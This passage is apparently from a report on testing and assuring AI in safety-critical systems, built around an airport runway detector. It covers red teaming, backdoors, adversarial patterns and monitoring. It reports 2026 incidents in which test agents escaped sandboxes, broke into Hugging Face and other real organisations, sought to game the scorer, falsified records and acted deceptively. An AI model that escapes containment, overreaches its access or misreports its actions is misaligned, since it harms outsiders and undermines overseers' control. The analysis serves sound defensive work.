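Suppose the airport installs a new detector and wants evidence that it misses at most 2% of vehicles in fog within the stated domain. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent crossings without a miss is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The testers need enough crossings that a detector with a 2% miss rate would have no more than a 5% chance of getting through them all:

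0.98<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ 149

If the detector finds all 149 vehicles, the airport can state with 95% confidence that the detector misses at most 2% of vehicles. For a limit of 0.1%, the airport needs the 2,995 crossings mentioned earlier.

A detector that meets the limit can still fail this test. One with a true miss rate of 1%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of finding 149 vehicles in a row. Testers can make this less likely by staging more crossings and allowing a miss or two.

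| Crossings | Misses allowed | Chance of passing at a true miss rate of 0.5% | At 1% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0 | 47% | 22% | 5% |
| 236 | 1 | 67% | 32% | 5% |
| 313 | 2 | 79% | 39% | 5% |

All three plans protect the airport equally well against accepting a detector at the limit. The longer plans mainly reduce the chance of rejecting a good detector, which helps both the supplier and the airport. The testers must choose a plan before they start, because extending a 149-crossing test to 236 after a miss gives a bad detector a second chance to pass.

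The calculation also requires the crossings to be independent, which is hard to arrange. If the team stages 20 crossings on each foggy morning, it can finish 149 in eight mornings. But crossings on the same morning share the same kind of fog, the same level of dirt on the lens and perhaps the same truck. If all the crossings on a given morning succeed or fail together, the team has effectively run only eight trials, and eight successes support only the claim that the miss rate is at most 31%. Using different trucks and staging fewer crossings on each of many mornings would be slower but much more informative.

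The stricter limit requires 2,995 crossings, which would take five years at 20 crossings a morning and 30 foggy mornings a year. The developers will have retrained the detector several times by then, so most of the results would be for versions that no longer exist.

Neither number limits an attacker's chance of success. The 149 crossings sample the airport's usual fog, trucks and light, and an attacker doesn't choose from these at random. Suppose one paint pattern in a million hides a truck from the detector. If each of the 2,995 test trucks had a different random pattern, the chance of including a harmful one would be about 0.3%. An attacker who found such a pattern using a copy of the model could reuse it and might succeed almost every time, even if tests had shown that the detector's miss rate was below 0.1%.

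Repeating one attack 149 times without success doesn't solve this either, because the next attacker may try something else.

### Planning backwards from the decision

The steps so far run from risks to tests, whereas claims-based assurance starts with the decision that someone has to make. Planners write down the claim that would justify the decision, divide it into smaller claims, and ask what evidence would support each. Jin and colleagues (2025) proposed a framework that uses this approach for the Pentagon. It is meant to let the military field useful AI quickly without overlooking critical risks or losing the trust of the people involved. The Pentagon's cyber testing manual similarly requires planners to link each cyber requirement to a test and each test to the decision it supports.

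Suppose the airport has to decide whether controllers may rely on the alert system this winter when visibility is between 300 and 800 metres.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The detector misses at most 2% of vehicles | Staged crossings in fog |
| The buried sensor finds most vehicles that the detector misses | Sensor readings from crossings where the detector failed |
| Controllers act on an alert in time | Simulator sessions with normal radio traffic |
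| Nobody can alter the video without raising an alarm | Attempts to alter it |
| The screen shows when visibility is too low | Crossings in thicker fog |

Writing the claims side by side makes it easier to see a conflict between them than listing the tests would. If the detector passes by finding all 149 vehicles, the crossings produce no misses and so provide no evidence about the second claim. The team has to plan separate crossings in which the detector is likely to fail. It could also drop tests that support no claim, such as another accuracy score for clear afternoons, which might be easy to collect but would not affect this decision.

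The danger of starting from the desired conclusion is that people look for evidence in its favour. A supplier that has to show nobody can alter the video may try ten attacks it expects to fail. One remedy is to record in advance which result would be enough to reject each claim, and to have someone outside the project choose the tests. For the third claim, the airport might agree that two late reactions in 100 simulated alerts would rule out relying on the system in fog.

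### Who sets the limit

Every claim in the table needs a limit, and testing can't determine what that limit should be. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* argues that AI programmes are loosening such limits. Nuclear and defence systems have risk thresholds developed over decades, but governments have not agreed on equivalent ones for AI. In their absence, the paper says, AI companies and AI safety organisations have promoted looser tolerances, citing an arms race and speculative existential risks, and have replaced established safety methods with vaguer ones. It calls for AI in military systems to meet the thresholds that already apply to other safety-critical and defence equipment.

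This could happen at the airport without anyone having bad intentions. Suppose the maximum miss rate in the first draft of the plan is 0.1%. The test team reports that testing to that limit would take five years, while testing to a limit of 2% would take only eight foggy mornings, so the limit in the final draft is 2%. By the earlier figures, this raises the expected loss the airport accepts from $100,000 to $2 million a year, though the change may look like a scheduling detail. The manual's rule against changing a plan because a component will fail would not prevent this, since it covers only changes to the test, not to the limit.

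The airport can reasonably reply that controllers working without the system overlook 10% of vehicles in the earlier example, and would do worse in fog. A system that misses 2% could prevent accidents this winter, and waiting five years for better evidence would also lead to collisions. This is a good argument for a different limit only if someone makes it openly, compares the whole system with current practice, and signs to accept the extra risk. The argument is weaker if controllers will look out of the window less, or if the airport plans to land more aircraft in fog because it has the system.

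The underlying disagreement is about what to do when nobody can test a system to the established limit. Developers may conclude that the limit is unrealistic for learned components, while a safety engineer may conclude that a learned component shouldn't perform the function alone, and change the design. The airport could keep its 0.1% limit by applying it to the detector and the buried sensor together. They would meet it if the detector missed at most 2% of vehicles and the sensor missed at most 5% of the vehicles that the detector missed.

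The 149 crossings cover the first figure. The second requires the sensor to find 59 vehicles in a row that the detector misses. At a natural miss rate of 2%, collecting 59 misses would take about 2,950 crossings, almost as many as testing for 0.1% directly would take. The redesign therefore saves time only if the testers can deliberately make the detector fail in realistic conditions. Covering the lens with a cloth would produce 59 misses in an hour, but it would not affect the sensor. The testers would need conditions that might disable both, such as ice, thick fog or a power fault.

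## Testing against attack and for recovery

If the runway detector and the buried sensor both send their data through one network switch, an intruder who gets into the switch can disable both at once. Staged crossings in fog will not reveal this weakness, so the airport also needs testers who try to break into the network. It also needs to know how long controllers would go without a working alert if an attack succeeded.

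### Cooperative and adversarial assessments

Operational testers in the United States military divide cyber testing into two stages. The first is a cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment, in which testers search for weaknesses with help from the people who run the system. The second is an adversarial assessment, in which a team attacks the system as a real adversary would.

DOT&E (2014), the Pentagon's office for operational testing, already described the first stage in a memo as an overt examination to find all significant vulnerabilities and assess the risk that someone will exploit them. Testers read documents, inspect equipment, interview staff, run automated scans and try passwords. OPTEVFOR, the Navy's test force, still lists both stages in its *Cyber Handbook* (2025).

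At the airport, the cooperative stage might show that the receiving computer accepts any frame with a matching checksum, that a switch still has its factory password, and that testers could replace the video in eight of 20 attempts. The airport can use these findings to plan repairs, but not to judge whether anyone would notice an attack, because the staff know who the testers are and when they are coming.

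The adversarial stage can show when events occur during an attack and how the attack affects the mission. Suppose the team enters the network at 10:00 and replaces the video at 10:20. A controller becomes suspicious at 10:50, and by 11:00 the tower is checking the runway by radio. Controllers therefore have no reliable alert for 40 minutes. If the exercise includes a landing simulator, the airport can also count how many aircraft controllers clear onto an occupied runway in that time.

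These figures would come from one team, one route and one shift. A team that fails to get in may just have run out of time, and another controller might have become suspicious after five minutes. The order of the stages helps a little, because an adversarial team that gets in with a factory password on the first morning learns almost nothing about how the airport would cope with a careful intruder.

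### What a learned component adds

Slides from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI, 2026) give examples of attacks that a password test would miss: malicious prompts, patches that systematically cause classification errors, and poisoned training data. Testers have to add such attacks to both stages.

In the cooperative stage, the supplier can hand over the detector's file so that testers can search for harmful paint patterns with full knowledge of its parameters. Testers can also add images with a harmless trigger to a copy of the training archive, retrain the detector on that copy and see whether the supplier's checks catch the backdoor. In the adversarial stage, the team should get the file only if a real attacker could plausibly have it. Otherwise the exercise measures the worst case, which the cooperative stage already covered.

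Testers also need to run the same test without the attack. When an intruder replaces the video, the reason for the missed alert is obvious, but a detector that misses a painted truck might have missed the same truck unpainted. Suppose it misses the painted truck in eight of 20 passes and an identical unpainted one in one of 20. If the paint made no difference, at least eight of the nine misses would fall on the painted truck only about 1% of the time, so this result is much stronger evidence that the paint matters than a single miss would be.

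A painted truck leaves nothing in the security logs, so the testers should also ask controllers afterwards whether they saw the truck and whether they suspected anything other than a dirty lens.

### Two kinds of red team

Few teams have the skills for all of this. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compares cyber and AI red teams through a systematic review of 69 papers on cyber red teams and 99 on AI red teams. All of the AI papers described a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. However, no AI paper reported agreeing terms with the system's owner beforehand, scanning the system, analysing its vulnerabilities or exploiting its ordinary software.

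Part of this contrast comes from how people classify papers, since a paper usually counts as AI red teaming because it attacks AI. Publications are also a poor guide to commercial practice, because companies that hire red teams seldom publish the results and researchers with a new attack have little reason to describe contract negotiations. The comparison is therefore better evidence of a gap between the two research literatures than between working teams.

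The paper also makes criticisms that don't depend on the count. AI red teams often don't state their threat model. They may work hard to get forbidden text out of a chatbot without asking whether an attacker could find the same text through a web search. Many of their tools are unmaintained research code, whereas cyber teams have well-maintained collections such as Kali Linux and Metasploit.

Vulnerability disclosure is also less reliable in AI. Researchers found a way to extract training data from a model and reported it to OpenAI, which patched the flaw. Google later released models with the same flaw.

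Cyber teams have different blind spots. They mostly consider harm to the organisation that hired them, and they are used to flaws that come from a single mistake and can be fixed with a small code change. But a learned component may fail only occasionally, because of training data collected years earlier.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that AI red teaming is a specialised form of cyber red teaming, which has already expanded to cover cloud services and internet-connected devices. They argue mainly that attackers take the easiest route, whether or not it goes through the AI. They add that components that are secure on their own can be vulnerable when combined.

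For example, a cyber team that gains read-only access to the runway detector's scores might rate the flaw as minor because an intruder could not change anything. An AI team that received the model at the start might never ask how an outsider would see those scores. But a contractor with that access could repaint a truck every night until its score fell below the alert level.

Some researchers would rather keep AI security separate from cyber security, with its own disclosure centres and bug bounties. They worry that cyber security would impose the wrong structure on AI while it is changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues reply that AI systems have the same kinds of vulnerabilities as other systems, even if they are a different kind of system.

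That reply is hard to reconcile with the rest of their paper. They report that researchers have spent over a decade studying altered images that fool classifiers, with little progress on a defence. They note that cyber security also has unpatchable flaws, such as Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, and the insecure protocol that routes internet traffic. The industry copes by patching known exploits and making attacks harder to carry out. But unpatchable flaws are exceptions in ordinary software, while many of the best-known flaws in learned components have no fix.

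Attackers' behaviour is still a good reason to run joint exercises. It matters less in deciding whether the same institutions should handle disclosure, because a shared test team could report an AI flaw to a specialist centre.

### How a joint exercise would run

A joint exercise starts with written rules of engagement. In the scheme that Sinha and colleagues propose, the host organisation defines the scope, the kinds of attacker and the evidence it wants, and gives legal protection to testers who act in good faith. The red team contributes its experience, stays within the agreed limits and responsibly discloses what it finds. The two sides also agree who will coordinate disclosure to others, and the host should allow publication after a grace period.

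The airport's rules might specify an attacker with a contractor's pass, $10,000 and no inside help. They might put the live runway lights and all aircraft off limits, and end the exercise after three weeks or when controllers in a simulator clear an aircraft onto an occupied runway.

The team would then estimate what each AI component is worth to the mission and how likely an attacker is to exploit it. It would scan the network and list the learned components in the same survey to compare routes of attack. If replacing the video takes two days and developing a paint pattern takes three weeks, a realistic attacker would replace the video. The team should try that first, and move on to the paint once the airport installs a message authentication code.

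The team repeats each attack on the detector in different light and weather, and searches for rare failures that random trials would probably miss.

Sinha and colleagues recommend reporting an unpatchable flaw as a class and each working attack as a separate vulnerability. The airport's report would therefore list the general flaw, that paint can hide vehicles from the detector, and the specific pattern that was found to work. If it described only the pattern, the supplier could train the detector on that pattern and close the case, although thousands of other patterns might work. The report should also recommend a design that stays safe when the detector fails, such as one with a second sensor.

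Disclosure may take longer than usual. Other airports may use the same detector, and publishing the pattern before they have a second sensor would put them at risk.

### CISA's case for ordinary software testing

CISA's position is broader. In *AI Red Teaming* (2024), CISA officials Spring and Bawa argued that AI red teaming is part of AI testing and that AI testing is part of software testing, which engineers have used for more than four decades. They responded to three supposed differences between AI and other software.

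AI can endanger people, as can conventional software. Software flaws in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths in the 1980s. One was a race condition, in which operations happen in the wrong order. Such errors are often hard to reproduce or trace to a single line of code.

The second supposed difference is that testers have to check whether AI works in unfamiliar conditions. Spring and Bawa reply that automatic brakes have to cope with slick roads and unexpected pedestrians whether or not they use AI.

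The third is that AI is unpredictable. Ordinary software can be unpredictable too, since changing one or a few bytes of its input can give an attacker control of a machine, as happened with the web server NGINX in 2021. Spring and Bawa also cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can determine the non-trivial behaviour of every program.

The theorem only weakly supports treating AI like other software. It rules out a single method that works for all programs, but engineers can still prove useful properties of particular programs, and Khlaaf's objection was that they mostly can't prove such properties for learned models. The Therac-25 is a better example because its failures were intermittent and deadly. But engineers who understood its race condition could rewrite the code, and they have no equivalent fix for a detector that misses green trucks.

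Spring and Bawa accept that AI needs different tools and some adaptation. They claim only that it doesn't need a separate testing process, which is easier to defend. With one process, the airport would have one schedule and one list of defects. A tester who found the clock on the vehicle record running slow would then know that the detector's scores were wrong too.

They also define red teaming differently, as safety and security evaluation by a third party. An outside laboratory's test of trucks driving through fog would count as red teaming under their definition, but not under Sinha and colleagues' definition, which requires a simulated adversary. A buyer whose contract specifies only "AI red teaming" could therefore receive either kind of test.

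### Harms that need no adversary

Critics can object that neither position properly covers social harm or safety. Sinha and colleagues partly concede this about cyber red teaming. They suggest consulting psychologists or sociologists about harms to users, and chemists or virologists about AI that could help someone develop weapons. They also recommend protecting testers from disturbing content and offering recovery services to those who see it.

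More experts would help a red team recognise harm, but the exercise would still test what an adversary can make the system do. Even without an adversary, a chatbot can worsen a user's depression during an ordinary conversation, and fog can hide a truck. To estimate how often such problems occur, testers have to sample normal use.

Software testing covers the fog case, because it has always included accidents, but it covers social harm less well. Spring and Bawa use NIST's definition of safety, which concerns danger to human life, health, property or the environment. A camera that also timed baggage handlers' rest breaks could meet its specification and pass every safety test, and the airport would learn of the problem only by asking the handlers. The objection is therefore right about many social harms but overstated for safety, because software testing can catch safety problems that red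 teaming misses.

An agent that exceeds its task is a harder case, because the software takes the adversary's place. Sinha and colleagues compare this to an insider threat, but wrote in 2025 that misaligned systems appeared to pose very little risk. The incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 make that assessment look dated. The frozen-camera test of the maintenance agent would cover this case, because the test needs no attacker.

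### FOREST: testing what happens after an attack

A red team can stop once it has put false video on the controller's screen, but the airport still needs to know what happens next. In *Methods in Support of Secure Cyber Resilient Engineering*, Beling (2024) separates two tasks. The first is to stop an attacker from reaching this point, which he calls a loss scenario. The second, which is the purpose of resilience, is to stop the scenario from ending in a loss, such as a collision. This second task is the same whether an intruder or a power fault disrupted the screen.

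Beling and colleagues developed the Framework for Operational Resilience in Engineering and System Test (FOREST) at the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), a university research centre funded by the Pentagon. It divides recovery into eight elements that testers can examine separately. In the first seven, named in slides from SERC (2021), the system detects that something is wrong (sensing), narrows down where (isolation) and has alternative ways to operate (options). Operators judge whether those alternatives work (evaluation), trust them enough to use them (confidence), are ready to do so (readiness) and carry out the switch (execution). The eighth covers decision support and keeping records for later analysis.

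The slides also suggest measures for each element. Testers can measure how quickly and accurately the system senses a problem, count its alternatives for each loss scenario, and compare the value of further diagnosis with the delay it causes.

That last comparison can matter a great deal on a runway. Suppose an aircraft lands every five minutes on average. The system takes 60 seconds to identify the detector's failure, 10 to switch to the buried sensor, and 20 to inform the controller. During those 90 seconds, an average of 0.3 aircraft land without a working alert. If technicians spend ten minutes finding the cause before they switch, the average rises to 2.3.

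The airport should therefore usually switch first and diagnose later. But if an intruder controls the network that carries the sensor's data, switching to the sensor could replace one false picture with another. It might be worth delaying the switch briefly to check for such an intruder, but not to complete a full diagnosis.

The basic design Beling describes resembles runtime assurance, with a monitor called a sentinel that triggers the switch. Other options include parts from different suppliers and several controllers that vote on critical actions. Each costs money, adds complexity or reduces performance. Engineers can simulate different detection and switching times to see which improvements would prevent the most losses.

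The published evidence for FOREST is limited. McDermott, Clifford and colleagues (2022) evaluated it on a fictional system, Silverfish, in *Framework for Operational Resilience in Engineering and System Test (FOREST) Part II*. SERC's *Measurable Requirements for Operational Resilience* describes a study that began in October 2022 to pilot FOREST in real use. It also says that resilience metrics and design tools are often immature or ineffective.

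### FAIREST: recovery for systems that learn

SERC's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Resilience Through Evaluation of Systems and Technology* (FAIREST, 2025), by a Virginia Tech team, adapts FOREST for AI. It covers the period between a drop in an AI-enabled system's performance and a redesign that fixes the cause. For the runway detector, this could be the months between the first time it misses a truck in fog and the delivery of a retrained model.

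FAIREST calls disturbances "catalysts" and divides them into adversarial and non-adversarial types. Deliberate poisoning of the training archive would be adversarial, while gradual drift in the runway images would not. Planners can use the list of catalysts to design experiments or assess risks. Applying both types to the same system would also show whether one recovery mechanism works for both.

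*FAIR* (2025), a separate framework for manufacturing with a similar name, sorts causes not by intent but by whether they arise in the data, the AI model, or the underlying computers and networks. A technician may find this more useful at first, because a dropped frame shows that something is wrong with the network well before anyone knows whether an intruder was involved.

SERC's later summary, *Framework for AI Resilience through Evaluation of Systems and Technology (FAIREST)* (2026), lists eight testable requirements. The tests beside them here are invented for the airport.

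| Requirement | Possible test at the airport |
|---|---|
| Degradation detection | Dim the video gradually and time the first warning |
| Root cause attribution | Produce the same drop with fog, dirt and an intruder, and see whether staff can tell them apart |
| Response | Check that the system switches to the buried sensor |
| Evaluation | Count the vehicles the sensor finds after the switch |
| Operator confidence | See whether controllers act on the sensor's alerts |
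| Operator readiness | Switch without warning during a busy shift |
| Execution assurance | Check that no old alerts remain on the screen |
| Retesting | Repeat the crossings and the attack after the repair |

The 2025 abstract refers to nine elements in three phases: resilience planning, resilient response, and human-AI teaming. Neither the abstract nor the summary identifies the ninth element or explains why there are only eight requirements. Seven of the requirements correspond roughly to FOREST's first seven elements, and the eighth is retesting. FAIREST's ninth element could be record-keeping, kept from FOREST, but this is a guess.

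The requirements also affect one another. A monitor that checks the detector once an hour and raises a false alarm in 1% of checks would produce about 88 false alarms a year. If the detector deteriorates four times a year and the monitor catches every case, only about one alarm in 23 would be real. The monitor would pass a test of degradation detection, but controllers would probably stop trusting its alarms, so the system would fail on operator confidence.

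When the repair involves retraining, the airport needs to repeat the recovery tests as well as the usual regression tests, because the monitor's baseline for normal performance may no longer fit the new model.

### The minefield simulation

The Virginia Tech team demonstrated FAIREST in a simulation in which several agents had to cross a minefield safely while visibility fell. A strategy based on FAIREST encountered fewer mines than a degraded model did. SERC's abstract and summary don't give the number of agents, mines or runs, or the size of the improvement.

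The number of runs matters because chance alone could produce such a result. Suppose two equally good strategies each encounter three mines per crossing on average, with random variation. If each strategy makes one crossing, the first will encounter fewer mines than the second about 42% of the time. A convincing comparison would need many crossings with different mine layouts.

The number of mines encountered has to be read together with how many agents finish and how long they take. Agents told to stop whenever visibility fell would encounter no further mines, but they wouldn't get across. A degraded model is also easy to beat. A tougher comparison would be with a simple rule that an engineer might choose without a framework, such as slowing down or following the track of the agent in front.

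The simulation used reduced visibility, a non-adversarial catalyst, so it did not test recovery from a cyberattack. FAIREST is also meant for planning tests of cyber survivability, and the team lists modelling cyberattacks as future work. An attacker could make recovery much harder by waiting for the agents to switch to their fallback strategy and then attacking it.

The simulation shows that the team could apply FAIREST to a specific task and produce a response that did better than no response in that setting. It doesn't provide a figure the airport could use for its buried sensor, or show that planners who use FAIREST would design better tests than planners who don't. Measuring the effect on test design would require giving the same system to teams with and without the framework and comparing the failures they find.

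Physical experiments could provide stronger evidence about recovery. *Quantitative Measurement of Cyber Resilience* describes a test bed for repeatable experiments that collect data on a truck's resilience to cyberattack as it travels its route. The airport could run similar experiments on a closed runway by cutting the video at random moments during staged crossings and timing how long controllers take to get a reliable alert back.

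## Risks created by the testing itself

If the network used to test a capable AI agent has a way out, the agent may reach other people's computers, as agents did several times in 2026. Testers can't protect others as easily as an airport can when it tests cutting the video on a closed runway. The airport can send every aircraft and vehicle away first, so a failed test harms nobody.

Suppose the airport builds a copy of its network to test whether the maintenance agent can restore a frozen camera. The test is only useful if the agent has real tools, such as those for running commands and logging in to machines. The agent gets a point whenever the camera comes back, no matter how it did it. A technician has connected the copy to the airport's real update server so that the agent can install software. The agent could earn its point by going through that server to the real network, and the runway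 lights might go off as they did when the agent rebooted the switch.

Tests of hacking ability are even more dangerous because the tasks reward breaking into systems, developers turn off some safeguards to measure the most a model can do, and they run the tests so often that even a rare accident becomes likely.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) with no direct internet access, but they could fetch software from a shared internal service. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, traces the problem back to the spring.

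| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training use the shared service to reach the internet, and an internal team notices some disallowed access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Agents' traffic crashes the service; responders find that agents had gained administrator access, and rebuild it |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
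| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects it to its own agents and begins containment |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI asked two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

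OpenAI blames a combination of impossible tasks, models trained to be persistent, and messages that drew other agents in. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Training had also rewarded some agents for getting around restrictions, and attempts to do so became more common during at least one training run.

The two reports differ on what the agents were looking for from Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were searching for solutions to the tasks, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. In their logged reasoning, the agents assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, but OpenAI had not installed any such check. The difference matters for planning because keeping solutions off the internet would remove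 only the first motive.

The reports' accounts of the logs are also hard to reconcile. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained falsified records of what an agent had done, all small-scale as far as they could tell. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both could be true if the logs accurately recorded false output, but a monitor reading them would still be misled.

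The outside investigation had limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. To read the transcripts, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. A commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that OpenAI should have given a neutral party the access and editorial independence that American transport accident investigators have.

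### Anthropic's three breached organisations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, a model had broken into real systems, affecting a total of three organisations. The earliest incidents happened in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, attributes them to a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside firm that provided the test environment. The instructions said the model was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online.

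In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems during the hour or so it was available. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after identifying the target as real. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had not noticed anything.

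Anthropic considers these incidents more an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had been told to break in and had been misinformed about where they were. That is a fair explanation of how the models got online, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7's behaviour. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the company was real, and in none of them did it stop for that reason. Correct network settings would have protected the company but would not have changed this behaviour.

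Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, 10,000 similar runs would have about a 35% chance of at least one break-in. The estimate is rough because four of the six runs used the same scenario, but it shows why the number of runs belongs in the risk calculation.

### 122 runs at the AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* explains that it tests models under permissive conditions, with some safety filters off, to find out what they can do. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), who quotes AISI's technical paper, writes that the activity lasted from 25 to 28 July and involved 122 attempts at two cyber challenges.

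AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, aimed at real people and organisations. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI tested seven models and that Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious sequence, an agent persistently and possibly deceptively targeted the maintainer of a software project. The maintainer rejected the agent's code, and AISI knows of no harm from any of the 19 actions.

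Unusual data transfers revealed the agents' activity on 28 July. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports that AISI contained the incident within about an hour, but that the activity had begun three days earlier.

AISI named five possible contributing factors. Out-Law mentions the disabled safeguards, the internet access and the lack of explicit instructions about what agents must not do online. It also reports that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the developers' models. That suspicion would be more plausible if the test had been run by a company with a product to sell, rather than by a government institute that had to admit losing control of it.

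AISI's rate of 8% of runs is not directly comparable with Anthropic's much lower rate, because AISI counted attempts, all of which failed, while Anthropic counted successful break-ins.

### What an ordinary cyber assessment would have caught

The OpenAI case shows most clearly which parts of such an accident lie outside a conventional cyber assessment.

| Part | At OpenAI | Would a conventional assessment have caught it? |
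|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Persistent agents with hacking skills, reduced safeguards and some impossible tasks | Probably not |
| Vulnerability | A shared service with a shared password, a route to the internet and unknown flaws | The password and the route, yes; the unknown flaws, perhaps |
| Consequence | A break-in at another company | Only if the planners counted harm to outsiders |

Testers looking for ways through a network would probably have mapped the route through the shared service and questioned the shared password. On 27 June the monitoring worked and staff investigated, but nobody stopped the test. An adversarial assessment might also have revealed that weakness in the response.

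Unsolvable tasks were part of the hazard, and security testers don't normally check for them. The benchmark's creators estimated that 30–40% of its targets were impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI's lower figure of 22% never solved is compatible with that estimate because the scorer accepted any correct answer, however the agent obtained it.

A mission-based cyber risk assessment might also have ranked the consequences of the break-in low, because ExploitGym's purpose is to produce a score, and a break-in at Hugging Face doesn't necessarily make that score less accurate. Touzet and colleagues object that ISO 31000 concerns an organisation's own risks, and the same objection applies to this kind of assessment.

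OpenAI's repair in early July addressed the vulnerability but left the hazard in place. Responders removed the shared password from new runs and blocked the flaw they had found. The same kind of agents then resumed the same kind of tasks and got back online by another route within a day or so. Setting aside the 198 unsolved tasks until someone had checked them would have given the agents less reason to look for another way online.

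### The ten practices as a test plan

NIST, the NSA and CISA defined a control incident in their ten voluntary practices, which cover five stages. ExecutiveGov reports that the practices draw partly on NIST's experience running secure tests of advanced models. The right-hand column of the table below applies them to the airport's maintenance agent.

| Stage | Practice | What the airport's plan might require |
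|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls | A disposable copy of the network that can contact only listed addresses |
| Prepare | 2. Get staff ready | A signed risk assessment and a rehearsed shutdown |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Records of commands, reasoning and network traffic |
| Detect | 4. Check and protect the monitors | An attempt to fool the monitor before the agent starts |
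| Respond | 5. Keep evidence | Saved logs, model version and refused actions |
| Respond | 6. Stop undesired activity | An automatic halt and cancelled passwords |
| Recover | 7. Verify containment before restarting | A rebuilt network and a replay of the incident |
| Report | 8. Work with affected parties | Contact details for everyone the agent could reach |
| Report | 9. Notify government | A list of legal duties and deadlines |
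| Report | 10. Share information publicly | A named person who decides what to publish |

According to the National Law Review article on the practices, a test should start or resume only when the organisation's leaders are satisfied with the risk. One risk assessment can cover many runs, which saves work, but the runs need to be alike. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board, so an assessment based on ten-minute runs would be a poor guide to runs lasting several days.

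**Isolation.** Planners should expect agents to find misconfigurations frequently. Before the test, the airport could therefore have a technician try to reach an outside address from the agent's machine. Anthropic lists careful checks of every internet path among the measures that could have prevented its incidents. Such a check would have found an open connection like Anthropic's, but not unknown flaws like those at OpenAI.

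**Monitoring.** The agencies recommend watching the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network. They also recommend canaries, which are traps that raise an alarm when an agent leaves its permitted area. The airport could leave a fake password outside the agent's limits and watch for anyone using it. Because OpenAI's agents falsified some records, the plan should also compare the transcripts with network logs that the agent can't alter.

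A plan has to define the event that ends a run, or the person on call will have to decide under pressure, as on 27 June. The airport might stop the agent automatically if it contacts any address that isn't on the list. If this rule mistakenly stops 5% of 200 runs, the airport loses ten runs, but waiting for a person to act could do much more damage. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code on one worker to administrative access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Participants in NIST's May workshop also warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk.

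Before restarting, testers should confirm containment by checking that monitors, network limits and shutdown controls work. They should also check that the new controls would have caught the incident, which they can do by replaying the recorded actions. A replay can only show that the old route is closed, so the airport would also need to search for others. If the incident happened during training, the recovery must not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect.

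Operators should notify affected parties, including those whose systems an agent only passed through on the way to its target. Anthropic identified its incidents on 24 July and notified the three organisations on 27 July, but was still trying to reach one of them on 30 July. The practices also call for people to verify key facts and for models from a different family to cross-check them. The METR and Redwood investigators' reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol would not have satisfied this.

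The practices don't specify how much risk the leaders should accept. The National Law Review article nevertheless predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably.

### Realism and containment

The safest way to test an agent is to give it no outside connections, but this can't show how the agent behaves online. By giving an agent live internet access, AISI learned that it might try to deceive a software maintainer. AISI could have tested much the same behaviour on a sealed network, with a staff member playing the maintainer, but only if the testers had thought of that scenario in advance.

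Cyber tests often include lifelike companies and websites, so an agent that accidentally escapes the test environment has little reason to treat a real company differently. In Anthropic's case, the realistic setting and the false statement about internet access made real targets look like part of the exercise. A convincing simulation therefore needs stronger isolation than a crude one.

Turning off safeguards involves a similar trade-off, because it helps testers estimate the most a model can do but makes the test less like the product. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software from its products could reduce agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A single test is therefore a poor way to measure both a model's maximum ability and what customers should expect from it.

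The airport could address these questions in separate tests. It would first test the agent without safeguards on a sealed copy of the network. Staff would answer the agent's emails, and a stored set of web pages would replace the internet. It would then test the agent with its normal safeguards and a few real connections through a monitored gateway. The second test could still cause harm, but only the less dangerous configuration would have access to the outside world.

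### What the developers changed

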